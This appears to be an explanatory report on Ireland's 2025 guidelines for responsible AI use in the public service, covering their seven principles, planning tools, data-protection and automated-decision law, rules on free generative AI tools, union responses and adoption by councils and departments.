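# Ireland's Guidelines for the Responsible Use of AI in the Public Service

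## Where the guidelines came from and whom they cover

The Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Service are the Irish government's advice to public bodies on when and how to use AI. The Department of Public Expenditure, which also oversees public service reform, issued them, and its minister, Jack Chambers, launched them on 8 May 2025. They are 84 pages long, according to *Irish government publishes new AI guidelines for public sector workers*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The guidelines replaced interim guidelines of about ten pages, which the government approved in January 2024.

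The Department of Public Expenditure's launch announcement, *Minister Chambers launches guidelines on the use of AI* (2025), states that the guidelines aim to "actively empower" public servants to use AI and to raise public trust in how the government uses it. The guidelines came with a decision framework for judging a possible use of AI, a "canvas" to fill in at the planning stage, and a guide to the life cycle of an AI system. The Institute of Public Administration, which trains Irish public servants, committed to teaching a course on applying the guidelines.

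### Whom they address

Ireland's public service is much larger than its civil service. It includes the civil servants of government departments and state agencies, but also, as The Journal's *AI can be used to create drafts of government reports* (2025) reported on launch day, workers in education, healthcare and the justice system. The Department's examples of early users are similarly varied. St. Vincent's University Hospital was exploring the use of AI to help with heart ultrasound scans, the Revenue Commissioners (the tax authority) were using language models to route taxpayers' queries, and the Department of Agriculture was developing a tool to find errors in grant applications.

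The guidelines also cover projects already under way, according to the Law Society Gazette's *State use of AI to retain human oversight* (2025), so a public body could not treat a pilot as exempt because it had started before May 2025. The Department's intended readers include technical staff and anyone else who designs, develops or delivers a public service, such as an official drafting a report with a chatbot or a team buying a system to screen applications.

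### From the EU's seven requirements to an Irish commitment

The Irish guidelines take their seven principles from the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published in 2019. The principles cover human control over AI, secure and reliable systems, the protection of personal data, openness with the people affected, fair treatment, the well-being of society and the environment, and accountability for results. The group also produced a checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, to help developers and users apply them. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) invokes the same European text when it lobbies ministers. Its director, Deirdre Malone, cited it in *Letter to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment*, in correspondence about the government's 2026 AI summit.

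Ireland's first national AI strategy, published in July 2021, promised a governance framework to guard against risk and support public trust. To deliver this framework, the government formed a working group on trustworthy AI, which a minister described in an answer to the Irish parliament on 25 April 2023 (Oireachtas, 2023). The minister's department (Enterprise, judging by the list of members) co-chaired the group with the Office of the Government Chief Information Officer, the state's central office for digital government. The members included twelve public bodies, among them the departments of Health, Justice, Social Protection and Education, the Defence Forces and the state's procurement office. There were also three outside experts: Barry O'Sullivan of University College Cork, Susan Leavy of University College Dublin, and Patricia Scanlon, then the government's AI Ambassador. The National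 Cyber Security Centre was about to join.

That is a broad group for what became a ten-page text, but almost all its members were prospective users. It included the department responsible for equality, but not IHREC or any trade union.

The group's work took most of 2023, when public servants already had access to chatbots. In October a minister told deputies that officials in one department did not use a particular chatbot for official business, and that the department had reminded staff of their responsibilities when using online tools it had not provided. The minister added that wider guidance from the working group would follow "in the near future" (Oireachtas, 2023).

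On 9 January 2024, Paschal Donohoe, then Minister for Public Expenditure, and Simon Coveney, then Minister for Enterprise, brought the guidance to Cabinet. The government instructed that all AI tools in the public service should comply with the seven requirements, and it approved the working group's interim guidelines to help public bodies do so. Later accounts tend to conflate these two decisions. The press release, the Government of Ireland's *Government commits to using trustworthy AI in the Public Service* (2024), linked the timing to the deal that EU legislators had just reached on the AI Act, the Union's new regulation on AI. Coveney presented the guidelines as preparation for that law, while Donohoe stressed that the public service "must not shy away" from AI's opportunities because of the risks.

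### The interim guidelines

The Department of Public Expenditure put the text online the same day, on a page titled *Interim Guidelines for Use of AI* (2024). The text opens with four kinds of use: making tasks such as planning and resource allocation more efficient, spotting trends and anomalies, giving personalised instruction, and creating content. For creating content, the working group had in mind routine documents, such as first drafts of letters, press releases and briefs.

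The Government of Ireland's *Interim Guidelines for Use of AI in the Public Service* (2024) makes the user of an AI system, not its developer, responsible for ensuring that the system is trustworthy, whether a public body builds the system itself or buys it. It adds, "This responsibility cannot be delegated." A hospital or county council therefore cannot answer a complaint by saying that its supplier is responsible. To support this, the working group recommended that public bodies write ethical considerations into a system's specification, that senior managers sign off specific ethics test cases, and that every user manual name a contact for ethical issues.

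The working group treated many uses of AI as low-risk, such as chatbots and inventory management. It counted a use as probably high-risk if the output could affect fundamental rights (such as privacy or a fair trial) or well-being (including health, education and job quality). It also copied nine areas from the draft AI Act, including recruitment, access to public benefits, policing and border control, and warned that the draft could still change.

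The well-being test is very broad. The introduction to the same document recommends AI for "smart scheduling", but a program that sets nurses' shifts plainly affects the quality of their jobs. It would therefore need the careful advance scrutiny that the working group reserved for high-risk uses. The document gives no way to decide how large an effect has to be. It does not forbid high-risk uses, whose benefits may outweigh the risks, and it advises bodies in doubt to seek expert guidance from the AI Advisory Council, a panel of independent experts that was just starting work.

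The remaining pages set out safeguards under five headings:

- **Human oversight.** Every AI tool must sit inside a process with human oversight. In a high-risk context a person must make the final decision, and someone must always check AI-generated material for sense and accuracy.
- **Bias.** Public bodies should test systems they build on data that represent the people who will use them, and evaluate bought systems before introducing them.
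- **Data protection and intellectual property.** Data must comply with the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, and suppliers must confirm that theirs do.
- **Skills.** Staff need to understand how a tool works well enough to notice when its results are off.
- **Cyber security.** Public bodies should have a risk assessment and a usage policy, because others may see what staff type into a public generative AI service.

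The working group wrote that under the GDPR "permission must be sought" to use personal data, but consent is only one of six legal grounds for processing, and public bodies mostly rely on others, such as the need to carry out a task the law gives them. An official who read the text would know what to worry about, but would have no form to fill in, no set order of steps to follow and no worked example to compare with.

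### What the longer document added

The 2025 guidelines mostly fill that gap. In the fullest press account, *Public service Guidelines on the use of AI focus on innovation*, Brian Sheehan (2025), a journalist at the trade publication Industrial Relations News, reports that the Department now sorts uses into four classes of risk. These are "unacceptable" risk, which covers prohibited systems, high risk, "limited" risk, where the issue is transparency, and no risk. The interim text had only high and low risk, with no category for prohibited systems, although some practices have been illegal under the AI Act since February 2025.

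The Department also illustrated the seven principles with examples, such as a department introducing a chatbot to answer queries. In 2024 the principles had appeared as a one-page list and a summary in an annex. The Department also added financial advice. It wants a body considering AI to make a business case, compare building with buying, and start from the option of doing nothing, partly because new technology tends to be expensive for early adopters. This advice is less enthusiastic than anything in the ministers' launch statements. The Department also wants bodies to evaluate a system against how things worked before.

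The guidelines' case studies cover internal operations, service delivery, oversight and policy-making, according to *Minister for Public Expenditure, National Development Plan Delivery and Reform statement* (2025), a ministerial statement of June 2025 that the deputy John McGuinness posted on his website. The minister said that the examples "demonstrate improved efficiency, responsiveness, and accuracy". However, at least two of the three that the Department chose for its launch announcement were still being explored or developed, so the improvement in those cases was still only hoped for.

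### Guidance, not law

The guidelines do not have the force of law. Colombia's Universidad de los Andes lists them as in force but not mandatory in its catalogue of government AI instruments. The seven principles have somewhat more weight because they rest on the Cabinet's instruction of January 2024, although the official wording varies. AI tools "should comply" in the press release, "must comply" in the interim guidelines, and "will comply" in the strategy document published later that year. A Cabinet instruction carries considerable weight within the administration, but it is not legislation, and the interim guidelines provided for no inspector and no penalty. Any legal duties a public body has over its use of AI come from data protection law, the AI Act and equality law.

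One advantage of guidance is that the Department can rewrite it without going to parliament. In a passage quoted by the Law Society Gazette, the Department calls the guidelines "a living document, adaptable to ongoing changes and emerging best practices" because, it says, both the technology and its regulation are changing fast.

The Department has already revised the guidelines at least once, though it is hard to tell what changed. The Colombian catalogue links to a file on the Irish government's server whose name includes the date 18 September 2025, four months after the launch. The catalogue also records "4 updates", without dates or details. The Department's page for the Government of Ireland's *Guidelines for the Responsible Use of AI in the Public Service* offers the text in English and Irish but no list of changes. The Department's full title changed during 2025, so the revision may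 have done little more than update the name on the cover, but that is a guess. The September file is the latest known version, and the press reports of May 2025 describe an earlier one.

The guidelines were still in use in the summer of 2026. On 30 June the National Cyber Security Centre published separate guidelines on deploying AI securely, with a risk assessment and worked examples. In the Law Society Gazette's *AI guidelines set out for public sector adoption* (2026), Chambers describes the new guidelines as another practical tool "alongside our guidelines for the responsible use of AI in the public service".

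### The strategies behind the guidelines

The guidelines also implement a national policy, which has shifted from preparing for AI towards pressing public bodies to adopt it.

The 2021 strategy, *AI - Here for Good*, included a strand on the public service, "AI Serving the Public". It required little of individual bodies. The summary by AI Watch, the European Commission's monitoring service, mentions an approach to adoption, training for public sector workers, and a fellowship to bring academics into government that a central board would consider.

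The government updated the strategy in 2024. The cover is dated October, while the Government of Ireland's *Digital and AI Strategy* page gives November as the publication date. The update formally ordered the guidelines. Action 4A in the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Ireland's National AI Strategy* (2024) assigns their publication to the Department of Public Expenditure, and the accompanying text promises detailed guidelines that "fully reflect" the AI Act. Other actions direct public service bodies to investigate uses of AI, including through pilots, share examples and lessons, help create a "safe space" for staff to experiment, and secure skilled people through recruitment and retraining. About 500 public servants had received targeted AI training by then, a small number for a workforce that includes the country's teachers and nurses.

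*Better Public Services*, the government's reform strategy from May 2023 to 2030, covers public services in general. It commits public bodies to providing digitally enabled services, using technology to address large social problems, and making services seamless and inclusive. AI is a means to those goals, and in its launch announcement the Department of Public Expenditure called the guidelines "an important step" towards achieving them.

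The fourth strategy, *Digital Ireland*, dates from 18 February 2026. It aims for all key public services to be digital by 2030, with 90% of their use taking place online. *Government Publishes new Digital & AI Strategy* (2026), the announcement from the Department of the Taoiseach (the Irish prime minister), promises public bodies an AI Advisory Unit, AI training and a National AI Fellowship. The fellowship, under consideration since 2021, is to embed AI expertise across government, according to *Irish Government Publishes New Digital and AI Strategy*, a briefing by the law firm Matheson. In return, public bodies are to adopt AI responsibly and use it to make services more responsive, efficient and personal, according to the official chapter summary, the Government of Ireland's *Apply*.

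In October 2026 the Taoiseach (head of government), Micheál Martin, took plans to Cabinet for a new committee on AI that he would chair, according to The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee* (2026). A month later officials had a paper ready for a Cabinet committee on AI in public service reform. In it they said the technology should improve services and waiting times for citizens, according to The Irish Times' *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told* (2026).

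## The seven principles and the steps for planning an AI project

The seven principles in the interim guidelines described a trustworthy AI system. In 2025 the Department attached a duty to each principle, usually through a short example. Its example for human oversight is a public body that wants to use AI to speed up applications by screening them for basic eligibility. This is a demanding case because a fault in the screening could deny people a grant or service they are entitled to. For example, a county council might want to screen applications for a means-tested grant that helps disabled people adapt their homes.

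### What each principle requires

The table's definitions come from the annex to the interim guidelines, where the Government of Ireland summarised the EU expert group's text. The duties date from 2025, and their wording follows Sheehan's account and RTÉ's *Government publishes new AI guidelines for public service*.

| Principle | Meaning | Duty on the public body |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | AI helps people make informed decisions and supports their rights, under human oversight | Keep someone in the organisation accountable for each component of the AI life cycle |
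| Technical robustness and safety | The system is secure, accurate and reliable, and has a fallback plan | Ensure "best-in-class" security, so that attackers cannot alter the system's decisions or shut it down |
| Privacy and data governance | The body protects personal data, checks its quality and controls access to it | Involve the data protection officer, complete a data protection impact assessment, and have a contingency plan ready at short notice |
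| Transparency | People know that they are dealing with AI and what its limits are, and can get an explanation that suits them | Tell users when they are interacting with an AI system or when AI has generated an output |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to disabled people, and those with a stake in it take part throughout | Assess the data for unfair bias and mitigate it "as much as possible" |
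| Societal and environmental well-being | The system benefits everyone, including future generations, and is environmentally sustainable | Consider the environmental impact and any harm to physical or mental well-being |
| Accountability | Someone answers for the system's results, auditors can examine it, and people can obtain redress | Set up clear structures, with a human accountable for the system |

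Some of these duties are easy to check, such as the council's duty to complete an impact assessment. Others have no obvious point at which they are met. "Best-in-class" security would be hard for a small public body to achieve, and a body that has mitigated bias "as much as possible" may still have a biased system. The fairness duty, as Sheehan reports it, sets no level of remaining bias at which the body should abandon the project.

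Checking the data is not enough, because bias can also come from the programmer or the user, as the interim guidelines warned. They suggested that AI might reduce human bias by leaving out identifiers that trigger it, but this is less effective than it seems because other details can reveal the same information. If the council removes ethnicity from its forms, an address at a halting site, where Traveller families live, still reveals it.

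The transparency duty covers more than chatbots, because the guidelines also require notice "where an output has been generated by an AI system". On a natural reading, the council would have to tell applicants about the screening even though they never deal with the software. It is less clear how the duty applies to a letter that AI drafted and an official then rewrote.

On accountability, the EU expert group wanted accessible redress for people harmed by a system. In summarising the 2025 duty, Sheehan mentions an accountable human but no route of appeal, which a rejected applicant would need most. Many public schemes have their own appeals process, so this gap may matter less in practice.

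### Whether to use AI at all

The first planning tool is the Decision Framework. *Ireland Issues Guidelines for Responsible AI Use in Public Service* (Werner, 2025), a news item for the AI-audit firm BABL AI, describes the framework as a way to assess whether AI is the right solution for a specific need. The team should record its answer in writing. *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (NCSC-IE, 2026), the National Cyber Security Centre's companion to the guidelines, includes a checklist question on whether the team has formally recorded its conclusion to proceed with AI.

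The council might not need AI. If eligibility depends on an address in the county and an income below a limit, an ordinary online form can check both more cheaply and with no risk of an odd result. AI becomes useful when somebody has to read documents such as scanned payslips or doctors' letters. A team that seriously asks whether it needs AI might therefore end up with a much smaller AI project than it had in mind.

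The next step is a business case. Its starting option is to do nothing, because early adopters tend to pay more than bodies that wait for other providers to enter the market. This is sensible advice, but it can't settle the matter alone, because prices may be about to fall again next year. Waiting also leaves applicants in unsuitable homes for longer. The option is more useful as a baseline. The Department asks for the system to be compared with what it replaced, so before installing anything, the council would need to know how long its officials take over an application and how often they get one wrong.

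If the council still wants to go ahead, the Department asks it to weigh building a system, buying one, or using a "free-of-charge" solution, considering implementation, speed and compatibility. A bought product will usually arrive sooner, but the council then depends on the supplier to explain why the system rejected somebody. Building gives the council more control but requires staff it may not have. NCSC-IE describes an imaginary department that builds an assistant on an open-source model to keep control of citizens' queries. The model may be free, but the department assigns a dedicated engineering team, hires a specialist partner and runs the system on a private cloud.

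The free option is also hard to reconcile with the Department's advice against free generative AI tools. Sanchez-Graells's *GenAI in the public sector* quotes a passage of the guidelines recommending that access to generative AI be "restricted by default", with exceptions based on an approved business case. The council therefore can't use a free chatbot to avoid the paperwork. The option makes more sense for open-source software that a public body runs itself, though that is an interpretation.

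### From the Canvas to the end of a system's life

The second tool is the Responsible AI Canvas. According to NCSC-IE, the team uses it to set out the project's scope and answer questions about human oversight, data handling and legal compliance. It also records what the public body commits to telling users. The council would have to write down who can overturn a rejection, which parts of an application the system reads, what law allows the council to process them, and what notice applicants receive.

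In NCSC-IE's worked examples, the team also classifies the system under the AI Act, where screening for public benefits is probably high-risk, and completes the data protection impact assessment. Under the GDPR, the assessment must describe the processing and its purpose, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out measures against those risks. An assessment is required only where processing is likely to create a high risk. One example in the GDPR is the systematic automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal effects, and the council would find it hard to argue that its screening falls outside this example. If the assessment leaves a high risk that the council can't reduce, the council must consult the Data Protection Commission, Ireland's regulator, before it starts processing.

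The AI Lifecycle Guidance takes over from there. Werner describes it as detailed guidance for each phase, and the Universidad de los Andes' catalogue records that the guidelines cover every stage from planning and data collection to evaluation and withdrawal. The security guidance follows a similar path and breaks it down into questions. These are NCSC-IE's questions, not the Department's, but they give a good idea of the work involved:

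- In design, which data will the system use, and which are out of bounds?
- In development, can the team trace the history of every data set, model and prompt, including who owns it?
- Before deployment, did the team set its performance benchmarks in advance, does the test plan cover fairness, and can staff safely switch the system off?
- In operation, does monitoring pick up a decline in performance, and does the team retest the system after each update?
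- At the end, who deletes the data and the model, and has the supplier confirmed that it deleted its own copies?

The question about benchmarks is important for the council because managers who see the test results before setting a benchmark will be tempted to accept whatever rate of wrongful rejections the system achieves. Monitoring is also important because a model that learned from past approvals could keep applying an old income limit after the government has raised it, and nobody would notice the error from the software's behaviour.

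None of the questions sets a numerical threshold, so the council has to choose its own acceptable error rate. The security guidance is advisory, like the Department's guidance.

### Permission and legal authority

The council first needs a lawful reason to process the applications. The interim guidelines' statement that "permission must be sought" is wrong if "permission" means consent, as most readers would assume.

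Besides consent, Article 6 of the GDPR lists five lawful bases: a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of somebody's vital interests, a task in the public interest or under official authority, and the organisation's legitimate interests. Public authorities may not use legitimate interests for their official tasks. They can use consent in theory, but the GDPR's recitals warn against relying on it where one side has clearly more power, and give public authorities as the example. A disabled applicant who needs a ramp can't easily refuse. People also have a right to withdraw their consent later.

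The council's natural legal basis is its public task, which EU or national law must provide for. Under Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, the processing must also be necessary for the task and proportionate to it. So the interim sentence directed officials to one of the legal bases least suited to them. "Permission" could have meant legal authority, but nobody would need to "seek" that from the applicant.

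Facial images and voice, also named in that passage, are personal data if they relate to an identifiable person, but the GDPR's stricter rules for biometric data apply only when an organisation processes them to identify somebody uniquely. The doctors' letters are a more immediate problem for the council because health data come under the stricter rules whatever the technology, so the council needs a further legal condition on top of its public task. People supplied the details in old applications to obtain a grant, so to train a model on them the council would have to show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one or find separate authority for it.

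The 2025 duty to involve the data protection officer and complete an impact assessment is better advice, because the officer should know which legal basis applies. Sheehan's account of the new duty does not repeat the claim about permission.

### Who makes the decision

The interim guidelines barred public bodies from passing responsibility for an AI system to its developer. They also required a human to make the final decision in high-risk contexts.

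The rule on responsibility is substantially unchanged. Someone in the organisation "must remain accountable for each component of the AI lifecycle", including components that a supplier built. If anything, the rule is now stricter, because the council must have an accountable person at every stage.

The rule on final decisions is much less certain to have survived, and no press account of the 2025 guidelines repeats it. The Government of Ireland says on its page for the guidelines that they work by "firmly placing the human in the process", and the Law Society Gazette reports that they recommend human oversight. Neither phrase means a human decides each case. The Journal lists "algorithms for decision-making" among the uses the guidelines describe. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence already in use in many parts of public service* (2025), the guidelines also mention using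 past behaviour to predict outcomes and so inform decisions.

The most likely explanation is that the Department moved to graded oversight. The EU expert group had described three forms of oversight. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision. With a human on the loop, a person can intervene while designing the system and monitors it in operation. With a human in command, a person oversees the system's overall activity and decides when to use it at all. NCSC-IE refers to "oversight levels" in the Department's framework and to human-in-the-loop controls "where the risk profile demands it". The result may therefore be close to the old rule for the riskiest systems, while monitoring might be enough for others. In RTÉ's *What is in the Govt's AI guidelines for public service?*, Catherine Dempsey, head of data management at the Department of Agriculture, describes "constant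 monitoring and evaluation" of an AI system there, which is oversight of the system as a whole and need not involve a person in every case.

The difference is large for an applicant. An official can be accountable for ten thousand automated rejections without having read a single one.

Data protection law fills part of the gap. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 uses the exception for national law. Where legislation authorises or requires an automated decision, a body may grant a request automatically. If it refuses one, it must let the person make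 representations, request human intervention and request an appeal. The GDPR places further limits on automated decisions that rely on health data.

The council could give its system any of three roles, and the rules treat them differently:

| What the system does | Interim rule for high-risk uses | GDPR and Irish law |
|---|---|---|
| Flags applications, and an official decides each one | Allowed | Outside Article 22 if the official really decides |
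| Approves clear cases and passes the rest to officials | Not allowed | Possible if legislation authorises it, with extra limits for health data |
| Rejects applications that fail the screening | Not allowed | Possible if legislation authorises it, with safeguards for the applicant and extra limits for health data |

The interim rule was stricter than Article 22 in that it would have stopped the council from approving obvious cases automatically. This is hard to defend, because a quick approval does an applicant no harm. The rule also covered high-risk decisions that involve no personal data, which fall outside Article 22. But it was only guidance, so a person could not enforce it in court as they can Article 22.

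The council's decisions may still fall under Article 22 even if an official signs each one. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. The court held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to an official who gets through hundreds of flagged applications a day and almost never disagrees with the software. In their guidance, the EU's data protection authorities ask for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. NCSC-IE similarly asks, in its checklist, for trained staff with the technical access and authority to override the system. The council would have to judge for itself how much time a reviewer should spend on each application.

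NCSC-IE gives a more cautious example, in which an imaginary department builds a public chatbot that answers questions about entitlements and directs people to the right process. By design, the chatbot "does not determine eligibility or anything else affecting a person's rights". The example is an illustration and does not ban such uses, but it stops just short of the use that the Department of Public Expenditure chose as its own example.

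### The unions' objections

Public service unions broadly welcomed the guidelines in May 2025, partly because they provide for human oversight of AI decisions. RTÉ reported that Ciaran Rohan, general secretary of the Association of Higher Civil and Public Servants (AHCPS), welcomed this oversight but also had "concerns about any reliance on 'algorithms' to inform decision making". His concern goes further than the interim rule, which let AI supply evidence as long as a human made the decision. A motion at the union's conference that week called for human decision-making and performance assessment to remain "exclusively reserved functions of human actors". The AHCPS represents senior staff, some of whom will presumably be the accountable people that the guidelines require, so they have a direct interest in being able to understand and overrule the systems they answer for.

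Rohan also complained that the Department had not spoken to the union before issuing the guidelines, and that they hardly dealt with the effect on jobs, according to RTÉ. Motions at the AHCPS conference raised the availability of retraining and called for AI not to replace existing positions, Sheehan reports. The health division of Fórsa, the country's largest public service union, was about to debate a motion for a consultative structure covering members across the health service.

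Catherine Keogh, Fórsa's national secretary, expected AI to put various jobs at risk, including skilled ones. She wanted workers to share in the gains, such as through a trial of a four-day week. She also said that people who use public services have "a reasonable expectation of being able to talk to a real person", in a statement quoted in Shanahan's article for the union, *AI use in public services should prioritise public safety and trust*. At Fórsa's conference the year before, members had also raised concerns about bias, data privacy and the use of AI to monitor workers.

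The minister, Jack Chambers, replied that wider use of AI is not intended to reduce numbers in the public service. He said staff who do repetitive work would move to different tasks, and the government would work with them to ensure "a human interface in all aspects of the AI solution". That promise answers Keogh's point about real people fairly directly. On jobs, he stated an intention but did not commit to retraining or consultation. Emer Higgins, the minister of state for digitalisation, said at the same launch that the guidelines would help to reduce "administrative burdens and financial cost". Both ministers could be right if the same staff handle more applications, or if the savings come from something other than pay. But a union official would want to know which posts the council would count as savings in its business case, and the do-nothing baseline gives the council a reason to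 work that out before it buys the system.

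## What the guidelines say about generative AI, and what public bodies do

The planning tools suit a project with a team and a budget. Officials often use generative AI without either, for example by pasting a draft into a chatbot in a browser. The Department's separate advice on generative AI is much less strict about what officials use it for than about which AI tools they use.

### What staff may use it for

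Public servants may use AI to draft documents, summarise reports, help with translations and create text, images, audio or video, RTÉ reported. The Department's examples include pulling the main points out of a long document, translating government publications automatically and making infographics for public awareness campaigns, according to The Journal.

Official advice was stricter in 2023. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber Security Guidance on Generative AI for Public Sector Bodies* (2023) told staff not to rely on generative AI to draft government policy, and not to use it to answer parliamentary questions or queries from the public. In 2025 the Department listed policy analysis and website chatbots among the acceptable uses.

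The Department did keep the NCSC's main safeguard, repeating its June 2023 wording that access be "restricted by default". *ChatGPT and Freedom of Information*, a briefing by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, sets out further conditions besides the approved business case. A body should assess the tools, adopt a usage policy and run an awareness programme before giving staff general access. The list of tasks therefore describes what a public body may authorise, and an official whose employer has not done this work should not use a chatbot to summarise even a harmless report.

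### The argument against free tools

The Department advises against free tools altogether, which RTÉ took to include ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The reasoning combines two points that RTÉ quotes from the guidelines, on training and oversight, with two that the NCSC spelled out in 2023:

1. Whatever an official types into a free tool goes to the company that runs it.
2. The company could use it to train the model.
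3. The model could later reveal it to somebody else.
4. The public body has no management or oversight of the tool, so it can't prevent this or find out that it has happened.

The company receives the text, as do the suppliers of most licensed chatbots, because those also run on the supplier's computers. The Department is right to be more careful about training, saying "could" where the NCSC says "almost certainly", because some free services let users opt out.

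The weakest step is the model revealing what it learned. Language models can reproduce passages from their training data, but mostly text that appears there many times, so a model is unlikely to reproduce a paragraph that one official pasted once. Theft is a more direct danger. The NCSC warned that prompts and answers stay attached to a user's account, where criminals could access them. An official's text could leak that way even if no model ever trained on it.

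These confidentiality concerns support only a rule against entering sensitive information, since asking a free chatbot to shorten a published leaflet reveals nothing confidential. The Department does list material to keep out of free tools, including personal data, commercially sensitive data and private government business. That list would be enough if confidentiality were the only concern.

The wider advice therefore depends on oversight. A council with no contract and no administrator's account can't see which staff use a tool or what they paste into it, so it has to trust each of them to recognise sensitive material. It may also struggle to answer freedom of information requests, because it can hardly search accounts that it doesn't know about. In March 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had to disclose his ChatGPT exchanges after *New Scientist* requested them. Mason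 Hayes & Curran think that Irish law would probably cover such records too, because it applies to records about official business wherever they are, if the public body has a legal right to obtain them.

The Dutch government reached a similar position for a different reason. Its infrastructure ministry's guidance, which Sanchez-Graells compares with the Irish text, says that generative AI tools used without a contract do not generally comply "demonstrably" with privacy and copyright law. A provider could in principle overcome the Dutch objection by proving that it complies, but that would not resolve the Irish objection, because the public body would still have no oversight.

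Sanchez-Graells, who studies public procurement, approves of both defaults but expects them to be hard to enforce. He names two ways around them: "shadow AI", where staff use free platforms without approval, and "AI creep", where suppliers add AI features to software that a body already has. The advice on free tools addresses only shadow AI. It doesn't cover a word processor that the body has under contract and that gains a writing assistant in an update, and staff may never notice that they have started using generative AI.

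### Whether a licence is enough

In 2023 the NCSC advised using enterprise versions, which allow a body to control access. Kris Shrishak, a technologist at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, doubts how much this helps. "The claim is that it's not the same as the public version," he said in the Dublin Inquirer's *While council staff are barred from using free AI chatbots*, adding that outsiders can't verify this. But he said that a licence holder, unlike a user of the free version, can in principle hold the company to its promises.

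The objection is valid up to a point. A contract gives the council a remedy if the supplier misuses its data, but no way to discover the misuse. The same centre, NCSC-IE, proposes some partial checks in its 2026 guidance. It advises public bodies to examine the supplier's security certificates and the reports behind them, confirm how long the supplier keeps data and which subcontractors handle it, and check every month that an update has not reset the opt-out from training. An auditor's report is better evidence than the supplier's marketing, but the monthly check confirms only that a setting is switched on, and the council still relies on the supplier to honour it. A body can avoid this reliance by running an open-source model on infrastructure it controls, at the considerable cost described earlier.

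A licence also does little to make a chatbot more accurate. Licensed and free chatbots can both invent facts, so staff have to check their answers. Shrishak calls these systems "probabilistic generators" that are accurate more by chance than by design, though this overstates the problem for tools that answer from a fixed set of documents and link to them.

### AI agents

An AI agent carries out a series of actions, such as searching files and sending messages, with little supervision. No press or legal account of the guidelines mentions agents, and the rules they report on generative AI cover what a person types in and what the tool produces. NCSC-IE mentions agents only in its further reading, which includes a catalogue of their security risks by OWASP, a software security organisation. The office assistant in NCSC-IE's worked example has no access to mailboxes, calendars or shared files,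 which NCSC-IE calls the simplest kind of deployment.

The general duties would still apply, including the duty to keep someone accountable for every component. But a policy on what staff may type does little to control an agent that can open a mailbox by itself, because the agent could disclose a letter that nobody pasted in. A body that wants to use agents has to set its own limits on what they can access.

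### Where public bodies stood in January 2025

The best picture of practice before the guidelines comes from Malcolm Byrne, the deputy who went on to chair the Oireachtas AI committee. He asked ministers about AI policies, training and the use of AI in drafting legislation, and by the end of January 2025 he had answers covering 18 departments and 40 other public bodies. The Irish Times analysed them:

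| | Departments (18) | Other bodies (40) |
|---|---|---|
| Training provided or planned | Half | Slightly more than half |
| Own AI policy in place or planned | About a third | About 60% |

These figures overstate what the public service has done because they include plans. Fewer than half of the organisations had provided training. Oddly, the departments, which set policy for everyone else, were less likely than their agencies to have their own AI policy. Many relied instead on general guidance from the NCSC and the working group. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a record from Dáil Éireann, the lower house of parliament, the Taoiseach's department said that it did so and that its staff were attending webinars and conferences. The enterprise department told the Dáil that it had issued a policy on generative AI to all staff.

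The policies varied widely. The Department of Finance, citing the NCSC, ruled out generative AI for answering parliamentary questions and for designing or drafting policy. The National Transport Authority prohibited it "by default" while acknowledging its potential benefits. Teagasc, which advises farmers and does agricultural research, said it used large language models and had to manage the risks they brought. The Agri-Food Regulator did not permit generative AI at all, in line with the Department of Agriculture. That department was nevertheless among the most active users of other kinds of AI.

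Fourteen departments ruled out using AI to design or formulate legislation, and there was no sign that any department had used it that way. Byrne saw "an abundance of caution" in the answers and hoped that the new guidelines would change attitudes. The guidelines may have partly done so, since their list of acceptable tasks is generous. But the NCSC had recommended a default ban like the Transport Authority's in 2023, and the Department recommended it again in May 2025, so a cautious manager could read the new guidelines and still leave existing restrictions in place.

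An undated eolas Magazine survey of departments also found that nearly all had discussed AI but very few were actively using generative AI for official business. The Department of Health, one of the more active, had trained 25 staff as part of a proof of concept, its minister told Dáil Éireann in April 2025. These are all official answers about official use, so they can't show how many public servants were using a free chatbot without telling anyone.

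### Councils, councillors and the police

By early 2026, Dublin's councils had turned the Department's advice into rules for staff. The Dublin Inquirer reported that Dublin City Council prohibits free tools for any council work and has bought licences for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. South Dublin County Council has a similar ban and a limited number of Copilot licences. Dún Laoghaire-Rathdown has no council-wide licence, but joined eight other local authorities in a 90-day Copilot pilot run by the Local Government Management Agency. Its policy, as its spokesperson described it, is looser, specifying which tools staff may use and forbidding them to enter sensitive or confidential information into public AI systems.

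The city council's rule does not cover elected councillors. South Dublin's spokesperson said the council has no role in telling its councillors which AI to use. In February 2026, Dublin City Council sent its councillors a training video on the free version of ChatGPT, probably by mistake. Cat O'Driscoll, a Social Democrats councillor, had asked for a different seminar, on Copilot. The video, made by the Association of Irish Local Government, covered press releases, social media posts and speaking points, and included an instruction to keep personal data and confidential material out of the tool.

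The exemption does little harm to anyone's privacy when a councillor uses AI for a speech or press release. But people also write to councillors about their housing, health and debts, and a councillor who pastes such a letter into a free chatbot creates the same risk as an official who does so. Data protection law still applies, but councillors have only the association's advice, while staff have a rule and a licensed alternative. O'Driscoll would not use either kind of tool to write for her. She said that if she asked for four paragraphs on air quality, she would lose influence over what she was saying.

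According to RTÉ, the national police said in June 2025 that their use of AI followed the guidelines and that they had no AI on their official network to "produce files/reports". The second claim covers only that network.

### The systems in use

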